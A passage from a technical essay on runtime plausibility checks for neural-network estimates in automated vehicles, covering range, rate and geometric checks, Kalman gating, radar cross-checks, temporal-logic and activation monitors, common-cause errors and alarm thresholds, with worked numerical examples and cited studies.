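Limits on acceleration have the same difficulty. Engineers can calculate the change in distance over two successive intervals and subtract one from the other. At ten reports a second, the result cannot exceed 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 m if the relative acceleration stays within 10 m/s², but reading errors can contribute up to 4 m. The check would then measure almost nothing but noise. Over one-second intervals, the physical limit rises to 10 m while the errors still contribute up to 4 m, which makes the check usable but slow.

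### Relations between outputs

The network reports an image box as well as a distance, and geometry connects them:

height = distance × box height / focal length

For a box 50 pixels high at a reported 80 m, the formula gives 80 × 50 / 1,000 = 4 m. No pedestrian is 4 m tall, so the distance, the box or the class is wrong. This check needs only one report, so it can work on an object that has just appeared.

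Checking a distance estimate against a person's possible height is quite a loose test. Suppose engineers allow heights from 0.5 m, for a crouching toddler, to 2.5 m, for a tall man with a child on his shoulders. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bounding box 50 pixels tall is then consistent with any distance from 10 to 50 m. Errors in the box add to the uncertainty, since a box 10 per cent too tall makes the person seem 10 per cent taller.

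The height check can reveal the constant 10 m error that the rate check missed, but only at close range. A 1.7 m tall adult who is 40 m away but reported at 50 m has an implied height of 2.1 m, which passes. The implied height exceeds the 2.5 m limit only when the true distance falls below about 21 m. By then the car has passed the 25 m point at which the braking function should have acted.

The estimate for the crouching pedestrian also passes this check. Someone 0.9 m high at 15 m is 60 pixels tall in the image, and at the reported 30 m the formula gives a height of 1.8 m, which is normal for a standing adult.

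The position of the feet also limits the possible distance. If the camera is 1.3 m above a flat road, the feet of a person 15 m away appear about 87 pixels below the horizon. At the reported 30 m, a point 87 pixels below the horizon would be 2.6 m below the camera, which is 1.3 m under the road surface, so the check can reject the reported distance. It still works if the car's nose dips by one degree, which moves the image by about 17 pixels. The feet would then be consistent with distances from about 12 to 19 m, which still excludes 30 m.

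The check assumes that the road is flat. If the car is on level ground and the road ahead falls by 1.3 m over 30 m, an ordinary gradient of about 4 per cent, a real pedestrian at 30 m has feet in exactly that position, and the check would reject the correct distance. It also fails when a parked car hides the feet.

Published systems contain rules like this. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. SMIRK's Rule Engine, written as ordinary software, applies heuristics such as "pedestrians do not fly in the air". A network trained only on images has no built-in constraint that enforces even this simple rule.

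### A battery's charge

The same three kinds of check apply to estimates that don't involve cameras. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a network that estimates a battery's state of charge (the percentage of its capacity that remains) from the preceding 300 measurements of voltage, current and temperature. If the network underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

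They treat the estimator as a sensor and take its typical failures from ISO 26262: values out of range, constant offsets, values stuck within the valid range, and oscillation. A range check from 0 to 100 per cent catches the first, but checks for the others require some knowledge of batteries.

For example, a cell with a capacity of 3 ampere-hours and a maximum current of 6 amperes can gain or lose charge at a rate of twice its capacity per hour, which is about 1.7 percentage points in 30 seconds. An estimate that swings by 10 points in that time is wrong. This check is useful because the network makes each prediction independently, so nothing in its design prevents a jump. If the car also measures the current, the check can detect a stuck value, because the charge has to fall while the battery delivers power. An offset is harder to find, but the voltage of a battery at rest roughly indicates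 its charge.

Skoglund and colleagues propose a monitor without machine learning that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates, but they tested the network without it. They forced single bits of the network's input data to stay at 0 or 1 and measured how far the estimates moved. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates and temperature faults the smallest, even though forcing bits to 0 had distorted the temperature data the most. The size of an input error therefore poorly predicts the size of the output error, and a limit on the inputs cannot replace a limit on the output.

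They left the evaluation of the monitor to later work, so nobody yet knows how many of these errors it would stop. The monitor relies on voltage, which is also the network's most influential input, so a stuck voltage reading could make both wrong.

### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

A correct limit can become wrong as the battery ages and loses capacity. Once the cell's capacity has fallen to 2.4 ampere-hours, the same 6 amperes change its charge by 2.1 points in 30 seconds, so a check that still used the 1.7-point limit would reject true values. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the limit for the oldest battery they expect, but the check then allows larger errors in estimates for a new battery.

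A limit that covers every true case is usually wide, because rare cases determine it. Almost no vehicle travels at 70 m/s, but allowing for that speed lets the reported distance grow by 6.5 m in a tenth of a second. With a maximum speed of 50 m/s, the limit would be 4.5 m. The check would then sometimes reject a correct distance to a very fast car, but a car pulling away at that speed poses little risk of collision. A tighter limit makes sense here because overestimating the distance is the dangerous error.

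The consequences of rejecting a true value depend on what the system does next. SMIRK brakes only if its confidence in a detection is high enough after the Rule Engine and a separate test for unfamiliar images, which are meant to prevent braking for objects that are not pedestrians. If a rule is too narrow, SMIRK may fail to brake for a real person, so the rule could cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent. If rejection instead made the car slow down, the same mistake would be an annoyance or, at worst, a risk to the driver behind.

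Some limits come from the operational design domain rather than physics. SMIRK's domain allows a maximum of 70 km/h for the car and less than 15 km/h for the pedestrian, so the distance cannot shrink by more than about 2.4 m in a tenth of a second. This limit is tight enough to be useful, but many people can run faster than 15 km/h, so a check based on it would reject correct distances to a sprinter. The alarm would be justified in one sense, because the car has left the conditions it was designed for, but it would not mean that the network had failed.

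Limits should depend on information available to the car, such as its own speed and the class of the object. Testers should keep assumptions about typical behaviour separate from physical limits, because an estimate that breaks an assumption is only a reason for suspicion, while one that breaks a physical limit proves there is an error somewhere.

### Rejecting, clipping or constraining

Once engineers have a limit, they can reject outputs that violate it, move those outputs within it, or build the network so that its outputs cannot violate it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) show that one constraint can serve several purposes. Their network outputs a driving command rather than an estimate, choosing whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate on a single-lane highway. They used assumed limits on speed, acceleration, braking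 and reaction time to derive a condition under which the car can always stop behind the vehicle ahead, and proved that this condition prevents collisions.

A monitor can test each command against this condition and substitute braking if the command fails. A shield is less drastic because it chooses the most probable of the network's commands that meet the condition. A camera network could use a shield if it reported a probability for each possible distance instead of a single number. Engineers can also try to prove that the network never breaks the condition. The attempt failed for the network that Prebet and colleagues trained, and the analysis found 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

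They also found that the simulator did not match its written description, in which the "brake" command always slows the car. In the supplied configuration, the command only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. A condition derived from the description would have allowed commands whose effect was the opposite of what the proof assumed.

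Clipping replaces an output that breaks a limit with the nearest allowed value. After a report of 40 m, the lowest plausible distance is 35.5 m, so clipping changes 31 m to 35.5 m. If the vehicle is at 31 m and the 40 m was the mistake, clipping adds 4.5 m to a correct distance. The clipped value is always at the edge of the allowed range. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that projecting a forbidden output onto the allowed set, the general form of clipping, puts it on the boundary. A reported 900 m becomes 200 m, and the braking function receives a valid distance with no sign of an error.

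Clipping is reasonable for small excesses. For example, a battery with an estimated charge of 100.3 per cent is almost certainly full. For larger excesses, the software should at least record that it changed the value.

Properly correcting an estimate requires more information than a physical limit contains. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, start from a network that estimates another vehicle's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement. A physical model calculates the reflections that the radar should have received from such a vehicle, given which sides face the sensor, how strongly they reflect, and how the turning wheels spread the measured speeds. The program compares these calculated reflections with the actual ones over a range of vehicle headings and keeps the heading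 that fits best.

On 1,192 real radar frames, the method improved heading accuracy by about 19 per cent over the network alone. It needs no earlier frames, which matters just before a crash, when an object may appear too suddenly for a rate check. But it takes the network's position and size estimates as given, so an error in either could make the heading wrong. Engert and colleagues set several of the model's parameters empirically for their own radar.

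Developers can also include the constraint in training, and Salay and Czarnecki would require them to do so as far as possible. A simple method is to add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = estimation error + λ × size of the violation

The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty for a violation. Physics-informed networks use such a penalty for departures from a physical equation, and *Fractional Differential Equation Physics-Informed Neural Network* (2025) applies one to battery states. The penalty makes violations less common but does not rule them out on new inputs. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares methods and lists no guarantee for soft penalties once the network is in use.

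To get a guarantee, developers have to change the network itself. If its last step converts a raw number z into a distance by d = 200 / (1 + e^(−z)), the result always lies between 0 and 200 m. For constraints that link several outputs, developers can add a projection layer, which moves the raw outputs into the allowed set. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer that fits any network. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that guarantees the outputs satisfy the constraints for every input, with driving as one of its applications. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the outputs strictly inside the allowed set, so they do not collect on its boundary.

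*Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) warns that adding the projection layer only after training increases the risk of overfitting, where the network fits its training data but does badly on new data. If the layer is present during training, the network learns to produce outputs that work with it.

Salay and Czarnecki consider building the partial specification into a model's structure the most effective way to ensure compliance. They are right about compliance, but a compliant output can still be inaccurate. A network that would have reported 900 m now reports 199 m, and a range check on the final output can never raise an alarm because that output is always within range. Developers who constrain a network this way should therefore monitor the raw output before the last step, where the 900 m is still visible.

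Sometimes a constraint also improves the estimates. *Virtual Temperature Sensors in Power Transformers Using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) describes a network that estimates temperatures inside large transformers in the electricity grid. Its structure follows the flow of heat between the winding, the oil and the surrounding air, and it calculates how the temperature changes over time instead of predicting each value separately. It had a lower median error than a conventional recurrent network on all 15 transformers tested. With only three months of training data, it produced useful forecasts, while the conventional network accounted for almost none of the variation in temperature.

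The resulting temperature curves are smooth, so sudden jumps are unlikely. But a slow drift would look as smooth as a correct estimate, so finding it takes a second source of information, such as a thermometer in the oil.

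## Checking an estimate against other sensors and models

If a pedestrian crouches 15 m ahead of the example car and the network estimates 30 m, range and rate checks can miss the error because both distances are well within physical limits. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the estimate. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) divides methods for detecting errors in a running network into three groups: comparing its outputs with another source, such as a second sensor; comparing its outputs over time; and monitoring its decision mechanism.

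### Predicting the next measurement

Software that tracks an object usually includes a motion model, which predicts where the object will be at the next measurement. The Kalman filter, a widely used program of this kind, keeps an estimate of the object's position and speed, along with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It predicts each measurement before it arrives, then uses the difference between the two to correct the estimate. Engineers call this difference the innovation. Rejecting measurements whose innovation is too large is called gating.

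How large is too large depends on the uncertainty, since a difference of 2 m means little if the prediction could easily be 3 m out. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the standard calculation:

ν = z − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

Z = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here z is the measurement, x̂ is the predicted position and speed, and H converts the prediction into an expected measurement. The innovation ν is the difference between the actual and expected measurements. P is the uncertainty of the prediction, R is the uncertainty of the measurement, and S combines the two. Z is the squared innovation normalized by S. The software accepts the measurement if Z does not exceed a threshold.

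If the model is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, Z follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on how many quantities the sensor measures. For two quantities, 99 per cent of correct measurements have a Z below 9.21 (−2 ln 0.01).

Suppose the filter predicts a pedestrian 27.5 m ahead and 1.0 m to the right. For the distance, the prediction has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 0.6 m and the measurement one of 0.8 m, which combine to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 m. The combined figure for the sideways position is 0.3 m. If the errors in the two directions are unrelated, the formula reduces to

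Z = (difference in distance / 1.0)² + (sideways difference / 0.3)²

The network now reports 30.0 m and 1.6 m. The differences are 2.5 m and 0.6 m, so Z = 6.25 + 4 = 10.25 and the software rejects the report. Neither difference would have failed alone, because the 99 per cent threshold for a single quantity is 6.63. A report of 29.5 m at the same sideways position gives Z = 8 and passes.

*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that Z depends only on the measurements, whereas the matching statistic for the filter's error requires the true state. Engineers can therefore calculate Z on thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings.

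The 99 per cent figure depends on the innovations having a mean of zero and a normal distribution. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) gives an example in which a half-second delay and an imperfect model shift the mean away from zero. A pedestrian who starts to run has a similar effect. If the filter assumes a steady walking pace, each measured position is ahead of the predicted one until the filter catches up. Until then, the check may reject correct measurements as the pedestrian runs into the road.

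Gating also distorts the statistics that engineers use to tune the filter. For two quantities, Z should average 2. If the software records only the measurements it accepts, the record omits the largest values and the average is too low. Or's formula gives an average of about 1.91 with a 99 per cent threshold and 1.49 with a 90 per cent threshold. An engineer who overlooks this may conclude that the sensor is more accurate than expected and reduce R, which tightens the gate and makes it reject more valid measurements. The average falls further if several people stand close together and the software always picks the measurement nearest to its prediction.

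A very uncertain filter, by contrast, accepts almost any measurement, because a large P makes Z small. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends new fault reports while the uncertainty exceeds a limit. The monitor also flags a robot whose rate of progress stays near zero, even if the innovation test passes. A frozen distance value needs a similar check, because a filter soon predicts a constant value very accurately.

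The most serious weakness for the example car is that the predictions come from the network's own earlier reports. Suppose the car approaches the crouching pedestrian at 10 m/s, so the true distance falls from 15 m to 14 m and then 13 m. The network doubles each value and reports 30, 28 and 26 m, so the reported distance shrinks at 20 m/s. A filter that also estimates the pedestrian's speed will attribute the extra 10 m/s to the pedestrian. From then on its predictions match the reports and Z stays small. The only sign of trouble is the inferred speed, because hardly anyone can run at 10 m/s, let alone move that fast while crouching.

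If the car has several sensors, engineers can run the test separately for each one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends keeping a moving average of Z for each sensor, which can expose a slow decline that no single value would reveal. In the book's storm example, the camera's measurements fail the test intermittently while the radar's remain normal.

### Checking a network against radar reflections

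The same formula works with a second sensor's reading in place of the prediction. Suppose a radar measures 15 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the camera network reports 30 m with a standard deviation of 3 m. The combined standard deviation is still about 3 m, so Z = (15 / 3)² = 25, far above the threshold of 6.63. This comparison would catch the error for the crouching pedestrian if the radar detects the person and the software matches the two readings correctly.

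It is harder to check a quantity that the second source does not measure directly. A radar gives the distance, direction and speed of individual reflecting points, but not the way a vehicle is facing. The heading correction by Engert and colleagues, described earlier, gets round this by comparing expected with actual reflections. In detail, their program takes the box that the network reports and proceeds as follows:

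1. It works out which sides of the box face the radar.
2. It divides the outer 30 cm of each side into cells 10 cm square and calculates how many reflections each cell should return and how strong they should be. The strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, and also as a surface turns away from the radar. Wheels return extra reflections, because parts of a rolling tyre move at anything from zero to twice the vehicle's speed and the radar separates reflections by speed.
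3. It sorts the actual reflections along the same sides.
4. It compares the expected and actual patterns of position, number and strength.
5. It repeats the calculation for 21 headings, from 10 degrees on one side of the network's estimate to 10 degrees on the other, and keeps the heading that matches best.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose all the expected reflections lie in the first cell along a bumper. If all the actual reflections lie in the second cell, the Wasserstein distance is 10 cm, and if they lie in the fourth, it is 30 cm. A cell-by-cell comparison would rate both cases as equally bad because the expected and actual reflections share no cell in either case. The Wasserstein distance suits this task because a slightly misaligned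 box shifts the reflections only slightly.

Before comparing two patterns, the program scales each to a total of one, so it compares only their shapes. A box that should have returned twice as many reflections can therefore still match perfectly. The program then rescales each of the three results to run from 0 to 1 across the 21 headings and adds them. In one example frame, the network's heading scored about 1.7 out of 3, and the lowest score was 6 degrees away. A less thorough search might have stopped at a smaller dip near 1 degree.

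On the test frames, this correction reduced the share of heading errors of at least 5 degrees from 23.7 to 15.9 per cent and raised the share below 2 degrees from 34.5 to 41.8 per cent. The search covers only 10 degrees each way, so it cannot reduce a 30-degree error below 20 degrees.

These results are for correcting estimates. Engert and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for rejecting them. Their score also cannot be used as it stands to set an alarm threshold, because the program rescales the results within each frame. Some heading therefore always comes out best, even if the network has placed the box around a hedge.

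An engineer could instead raise an alarm whenever the best heading differs from the network's by more than a set angle. One of the paper's tests suggests that this angle would have to be quite large. When the program was given the vehicle's true position, size and heading in 7,324 frames, its best heading still differed from the true one by an average of 3.35 degrees. An alarm set at 3 degrees would therefore go off for many correct headings.

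The data are also limited. A stationary radar with a range of 25 m recorded one test vehicle in an indoor facility, so the results don't show how the method would perform with a different vehicle, such as a lorry, or in rain. At roughly 120 frames per run, the 1,192 test frames amount to about ten runs. The statistical test treats the frames as independent, but neighbouring frames in a run are similar, so the test makes the improvement look more certain than it is.

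### Faults in a roadside sensor network

In an earlier study, *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) looked for persistent faults in a network of many sensors. They simulated roadside sensors that supply automated vehicles with lists of nearby objects. A central computer merges the lists and calculates how likely each object is to exist.

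For each sensor, the software divides a total belief of one among "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown", where "unknown" means the sensor's evidence is not enough to decide. It assigns more belief to "unknown" if the object is outside the sensor's field of view or should be hidden behind another object. It assigns more to "does not exist" if the object's position is off the road on a digital map or its speed exceeds 80 m/s. The software then combines the beliefs from all the sensors, and treats any merged object less than 2 m long and wide that moves faster than 20 m/s as unknown. The final probability of existence is the belief in "exists" plus half the belief in "unknown", so beliefs of 0.7 and 0.2 give 0.8.

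The software also counts a miss when a sensor fails to report an object that other sensors place in its clear view:

miss ratio = misses / (misses + observations)

It separately counts unexpected observations, which are mostly objects that a sensor reports from beyond its normal range.

Geissler and colleagues simulated twelve radars spaced 50 m apart along a four-lane highway and two lidars at opposite corners of a city junction. They then injected one fault at a time. They chose the faults from experience with real roadside projects, which is error guessing applied to a plausibility check.

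| Injected fault | Probability of existence nearby | Miss ratio | Unexpected observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar turned by a few degrees | Falls | Rises for the turned radar | Fall for the turned radar |
| Radar software too quick to confirm objects | Falls | Rises for the neighbouring radars | No clear change |
| Lidar partly blinded, as if by mud | Falls | Rises for the blinded lidar | Not part of the reported pattern |

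When the over-quick software reports objects that do not exist, the healthy radars cannot confirm them, so these count as misses by the healthy radars. On the highway, a rise in the miss ratios of the radars on both sides suggests that the radar between them is faulty. The junction has only two lidars, so this comparison is not possible there. If the miss ratio of one lidar rises, that lidar may be partly blind, or the other may be reporting false objects. Geissler and colleagues argue that the miss ratio identifies the faulty lidar even with two sensors, but this seems to require knowing which kind of fault has occurred.

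They diagnosed a fault when the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average over 5-second periods did not overlap with that of the fault-free case. A car at 25 m/s covers 125 m in that time, so the method is better at finding a sensor that needs repair than at stopping a car from acting on one wrong distance. They reported distinct patterns but no detection rates, and they assumed only one fault at a time.

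Engert and colleagues' later method needs only one frame. Geissler and colleagues built their checks into the program that merges the objects. Later monitors by other researchers read rules written in a formal language, so an engineer can add a rule without rewriting the monitor.

### Rules over time and space

A temporal logic is a notation for statements about order and duration, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "in the previous frame". Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitor that evaluates such rules on each new frame from an object detector and tracker. One of their rules says that if the detector is confident about an object well inside the image, the object must have been there in the previous frame too. In slightly simplified symbols:

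∀ id: (P(id) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id)) ⇒ previous(P(id) > 0.7)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and". P(id) is the detector's confidence in the object with identity id, and inside(id) means that the object's box is away from the edges of the image. The inputs are the boxes, identities and confidences from the current and previous frames, and the output shows whether the rule holds.

The condition about the edges prevents false alarms when objects enter the camera's view, but not when a person steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the image. The first confident detection of that person breaks the rule, although it is correct and urgent. One of Balakrishnan and colleagues' own simulated scenes has a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road.

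Another of their rules requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 per cent. Suppose a distant pedestrian is standing still, the pedestrian's box is 20 pixels wide, and the example car turns at 10 degrees per second. The image then shifts by about 17 pixels in a tenth of a second, so the overlap is only 15 per cent and the rule would fail.

A formal rule can also differ from the words it is meant to express. As printed, the formula for the overlap rule requires the previous frame to contain some object for which "this is the same object" implies "the boxes overlap enough". Under the usual meaning of "implies", any different object satisfies this condition, so the rule would hold whenever the previous frame contained a second object, however far the first had jumped. Replacing "implies" with "and" would fix it.

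Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how fast the monitor runs but did not measure how many errors it finds. With an average of two objects, each rule took about 0.007 milliseconds per frame. With ten objects, the rules took 0.54 and 0.63 milliseconds. These times are negligible when frames arrive 100 milliseconds apart, but they grow exponentially with the number of objects that a single rule relates to one another.

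Rules like these also depend on the tracker. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a richer logic for space and time, and it assumes that the tracker gives each object a unique identity in every frame. If the tracker swaps the identities of two people, a rule can fail even though both detections were correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, no such rule fails, because there is no object to apply it to.

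Engineers can also base rules on sources other than their own expectations. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how some researchers turned clauses of the highway code into logical assertions, and others learned from data how large boxes usually are in each part of an image.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, did measure accuracy, for rules about the safety of a traffic scene. A rule might say that a car's clearance c has been at least 2 m in the current step and the four before it:

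□[0,4] (c ≥ 2)

The symbol □ means "always", and the brackets give the period, counting backwards. If the clearances were 3.1, 2.8, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.5 m, the smallest margin above 2 m was 0.2 m. The monitor estimates this margin from images, so it subtracts an allowance for its own error. Hoxha and colleagues set the allowance using recordings with known answers, so that the result is no higher than the true margin in at least 90 per cent of cases. With an allowance of 0.8 m, the result is −0.6 m, and the monitor does not certify the period as safe.

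Two designs were tested on 567 traffic scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo, drawn as small overhead images. With the design that estimates the smallest margin directly, one safety condition held in 62 per cent of the time steps. The monitor certified 32.6 per cent of all steps, and 91.4 per cent of these certificates were correct.

Another condition held in 96 per cent of the steps, and 98.5 per cent of its certificates were correct, but the monitor also certified 31.9 per cent of the steps in which the condition failed. When a guarantee averages over all steps, the errors can be concentrated in the dangerous ones. A stricter calibration that covers each scene as a whole eliminated the false certificates, but the monitor then certified only 52 per cent of the steps for this condition and 4.3 per cent for the other. Both guarantees assume that new scenes resemble those in the calibration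 set.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal rules without using physical quantities. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. A condition holds if the current embedding is close enough to that of a reference image. In one example, a robot's gripper must not hold an object, and the distance to the nearest reference image must stay below 0.409. The distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427 over four frames, and the rule fails in the last frame, where the gripper has closed on the object.

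On recordings of real robots, their monitor achieved a mean F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a general model for images and text. A score of 1 means no missed events and no false alarms. They acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret the conditions. An engineer can justify a limit of 2 m by citing a braking distance, but has no such argument for a limit of 0.409.

### Monitoring activity inside the network

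Some monitors look for signs of error inside the network instead of applying rules. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one for a network that finds road users in lidar data. It is meant to detect missed objects, which no check on an estimate can do, because the network produces no estimate for an object it misses.

The monitor reads the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates. These come in 384 channels, each a map of the scene. For every channel the monitor calculates the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small second network takes these numbers from the last four frames and outputs the probability that the detector is missing something. Yatbaz and colleagues trained it on frames in which they knew whether the detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead.

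The detector missed at least one object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, the monitor scored the frame with the miss higher 70.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a similar monitor that used only one frame achieved 68.6 per cent. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain both more missed objects and more confident detections.

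To catch 95 per cent of the frames with misses, the monitor has to raise a false alarm in 75.9 per cent of the frames without misses. In this test that means about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so about 18 per cent of the alarms would be correct, hardly more than the 15 per cent from flagging frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues sensibly call the monitor a supplementary signal rather than a safety mechanism in its own right.

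An alarm from this monitor also gives no physical reason. It means only that similar activation patterns tended to accompany misses in the training data. It doesn't show which object is missing, or whether the detector missed it entirely or placed it more than 3 m from its true position. A failed height check at least narrows the problem to the distance, the box or the class. However, the monitor's second network needs only about 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, and the monitor can respond to failures that nobody has written a rule for.

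### Shared causes of error

A check is much less useful if the conditions that cause the network to fail also cause the check to fail. Suppose each fails in about 1 per cent of cases. If their failures were independent, they would fail together in about 1 case in 10,000. But suppose there is fog 1 per cent of the time, and each fails half the time in fog and 0.5 per cent of the time in clear air. Each still fails in about 1 per cent of cases overall, but they now fail together in about 1 case in 400, even if their failures are independent within each type of weather.

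*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) models errors in this way, with a hidden event that affects several outputs at once. The errors are independent given the event, but not over all cases. Engineers therefore cannot multiply two failure rates from mixed driving to estimate how often an error will get past a check.

Using different types of sensor helps, because few conditions affect them all equally. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. It also describes faults that using different types of sensor does not solve. A software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration fault, such as a wrong value for a sensor's position or angle, shifts everything the sensor reports, while the sensor appears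 to work normally. An angle error of 1 degree shifts the reported position of an object 50 m away sideways by almost 0.9 m.

Separate networks can also make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports experiments in which networks classified three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits seen from different directions. It concludes that errors should not be assumed to be independent, even when the networks use different data. Because the experiments used digits rather than camera or radar data, they do not show how strongly errors would coincide in a car. But the warning applies to Geissler and colleagues' junction, where the same type of network processed the data from both lidars. If that type of network tends to miss people who crouch, both lidars may miss the same person, and neither miss ratio will rise.

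Combining the sensors too early can also weaken a check. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a car which merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of its surroundings has redundancy but not independence. Suppose the software averages the camera's estimate of 30 m and the radar's estimate of 15 m to get 22.5 m. A check that compares this average with the radar's estimate finds a gap of 7.5 m instead of 15 m, because the radar's estimate counts for half of the average.

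A motion model can sometimes reveal an error that all the sensor readings share. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) simulates a robot that measures its distance and direction to three fixed beacons, and adds the same angle to all three directions. At any single moment, the readings look the same as if the robot had turned by that angle. Only the prediction from the robot's earlier movement shows that it cannot have turned so far.

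Many checks also rely on the output they are meant to test. Engert and colleagues' program takes the network's position and size as given. It also uses the same radar data as the network, so stray reflections can cause errors in both. The temporal rules take identities from the tracker. Such checks can still find errors, but only in the parts of the output that they do not rely on.

The crouching pedestrian shows how easily this dependence can arise. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, so a crouching person does not appear twice as far away. But the check has to find the right echo, and an obvious way is to search near the position the network reports. At 30 m it may find nothing, or a parked car that appears to confirm the mistake. A better check would look along the line of sight for anything nearer than 30 m.

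## Setting alarm thresholds, responding to alarms and testing the checks

A camera and a radar never agree exactly on a distance, so engineers have to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. A lower threshold reduces missed errors, in which a dangerous estimate passes the check, but increases false alarms, in which the check rejects an acceptable estimate.

Suppose the difference between the two distances follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m when both sensors work properly. The camera network then starts to report distances that are 5 m too long. At ten reports a second, the choice of threshold has these effects:

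| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of missing the 5 m error in one report |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 97 an hour | 2% |
| 3.89 m | 3.6 an hour | 13% |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 48 hours | 50% |

With a threshold of 3.89 m, the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000 per estimate. The network produces 36,000 estimates an hour, so this threshold gives an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour.

One false alarm in 48 hours is probably too optimistic, because real differences rarely follow a normal distribution so far from the average. If the radar measures a road sign instead of the vehicle once in 10,000 reports, and the two are 30 m apart, this alone adds 3.6 false alarms an hour at any of these thresholds. Engineers therefore have to measure the rate on recordings of real driving.

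The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after each one. If the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, the 3.89 m threshold produces 3,600 false alarms for every dangerous error. Braking hard at each alarm would probably cause more accidents than the errors themselves, but nobody would notice if the car only ignored one report. A team can therefore use a low threshold for discarding a report and a higher one for braking.

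### Waiting for confirmation

Engineers often reduce false alarms by requiring several violations in a row. A check that requires three raises the alarm two reports later, a delay of 0.2 s. A car at 25 m/s covers 5 m in that time. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² and would have stopped just short of an obstacle without the delay, it now hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

Successive images look nearly alike, so their errors are not independent, and the benefit of requiring three violations in a row can't be calculated by multiplying probabilities. Multiplying would wrongly give three false violations in a row a probability of (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion, which would mean the car raised one false alarm in about 28 million hours.

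Suppose instead that each false violation has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next report. A run of violations then lasts two reports on average, so the 3.6 violations an hour come in about 1.8 runs. A quarter of these runs reach a third report, which gives 0.45 false alarms an hour, or one every 2 hours and 13 minutes. This is about 12 million times the rate calculated by multiplication.

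If a false violation has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next report, there are only 0.36 runs an hour, but 81 per cent of them reach a third report. Waiting for the third report then removes only about a fifth of the alarms and still delays the alarm by 0.2 s. Engineers should therefore check how long false violations last in their recordings before deciding how long to wait.

Waiting for three violations in a row also causes more missed errors. A 5 m error exceeds the 3.89 m threshold in 87 per cent of reports. If the noise in successive reports is independent, the first three reports all exceed it only 65 per cent of the time. An error that appears in every other frame never produces three violations in a row, but a rule that requires three violations in the last five reports would catch it after 0.4 s.

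The car can immediately discard each report that breaks a limit, and wait until the third violation before it treats the network as unreliable.

### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to discard the report and hold the last accepted value, but that value soon goes out of date. If the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s, the held distance is 2.5 m too long after one discarded report (0.1 s) and 25 m too long after one second. Subtracting the distance the car has travelled removes this error, but not any error caused by the other vehicle moving. A held value therefore needs a time limit, and engineers have to decide what the system does when that limit is reached.

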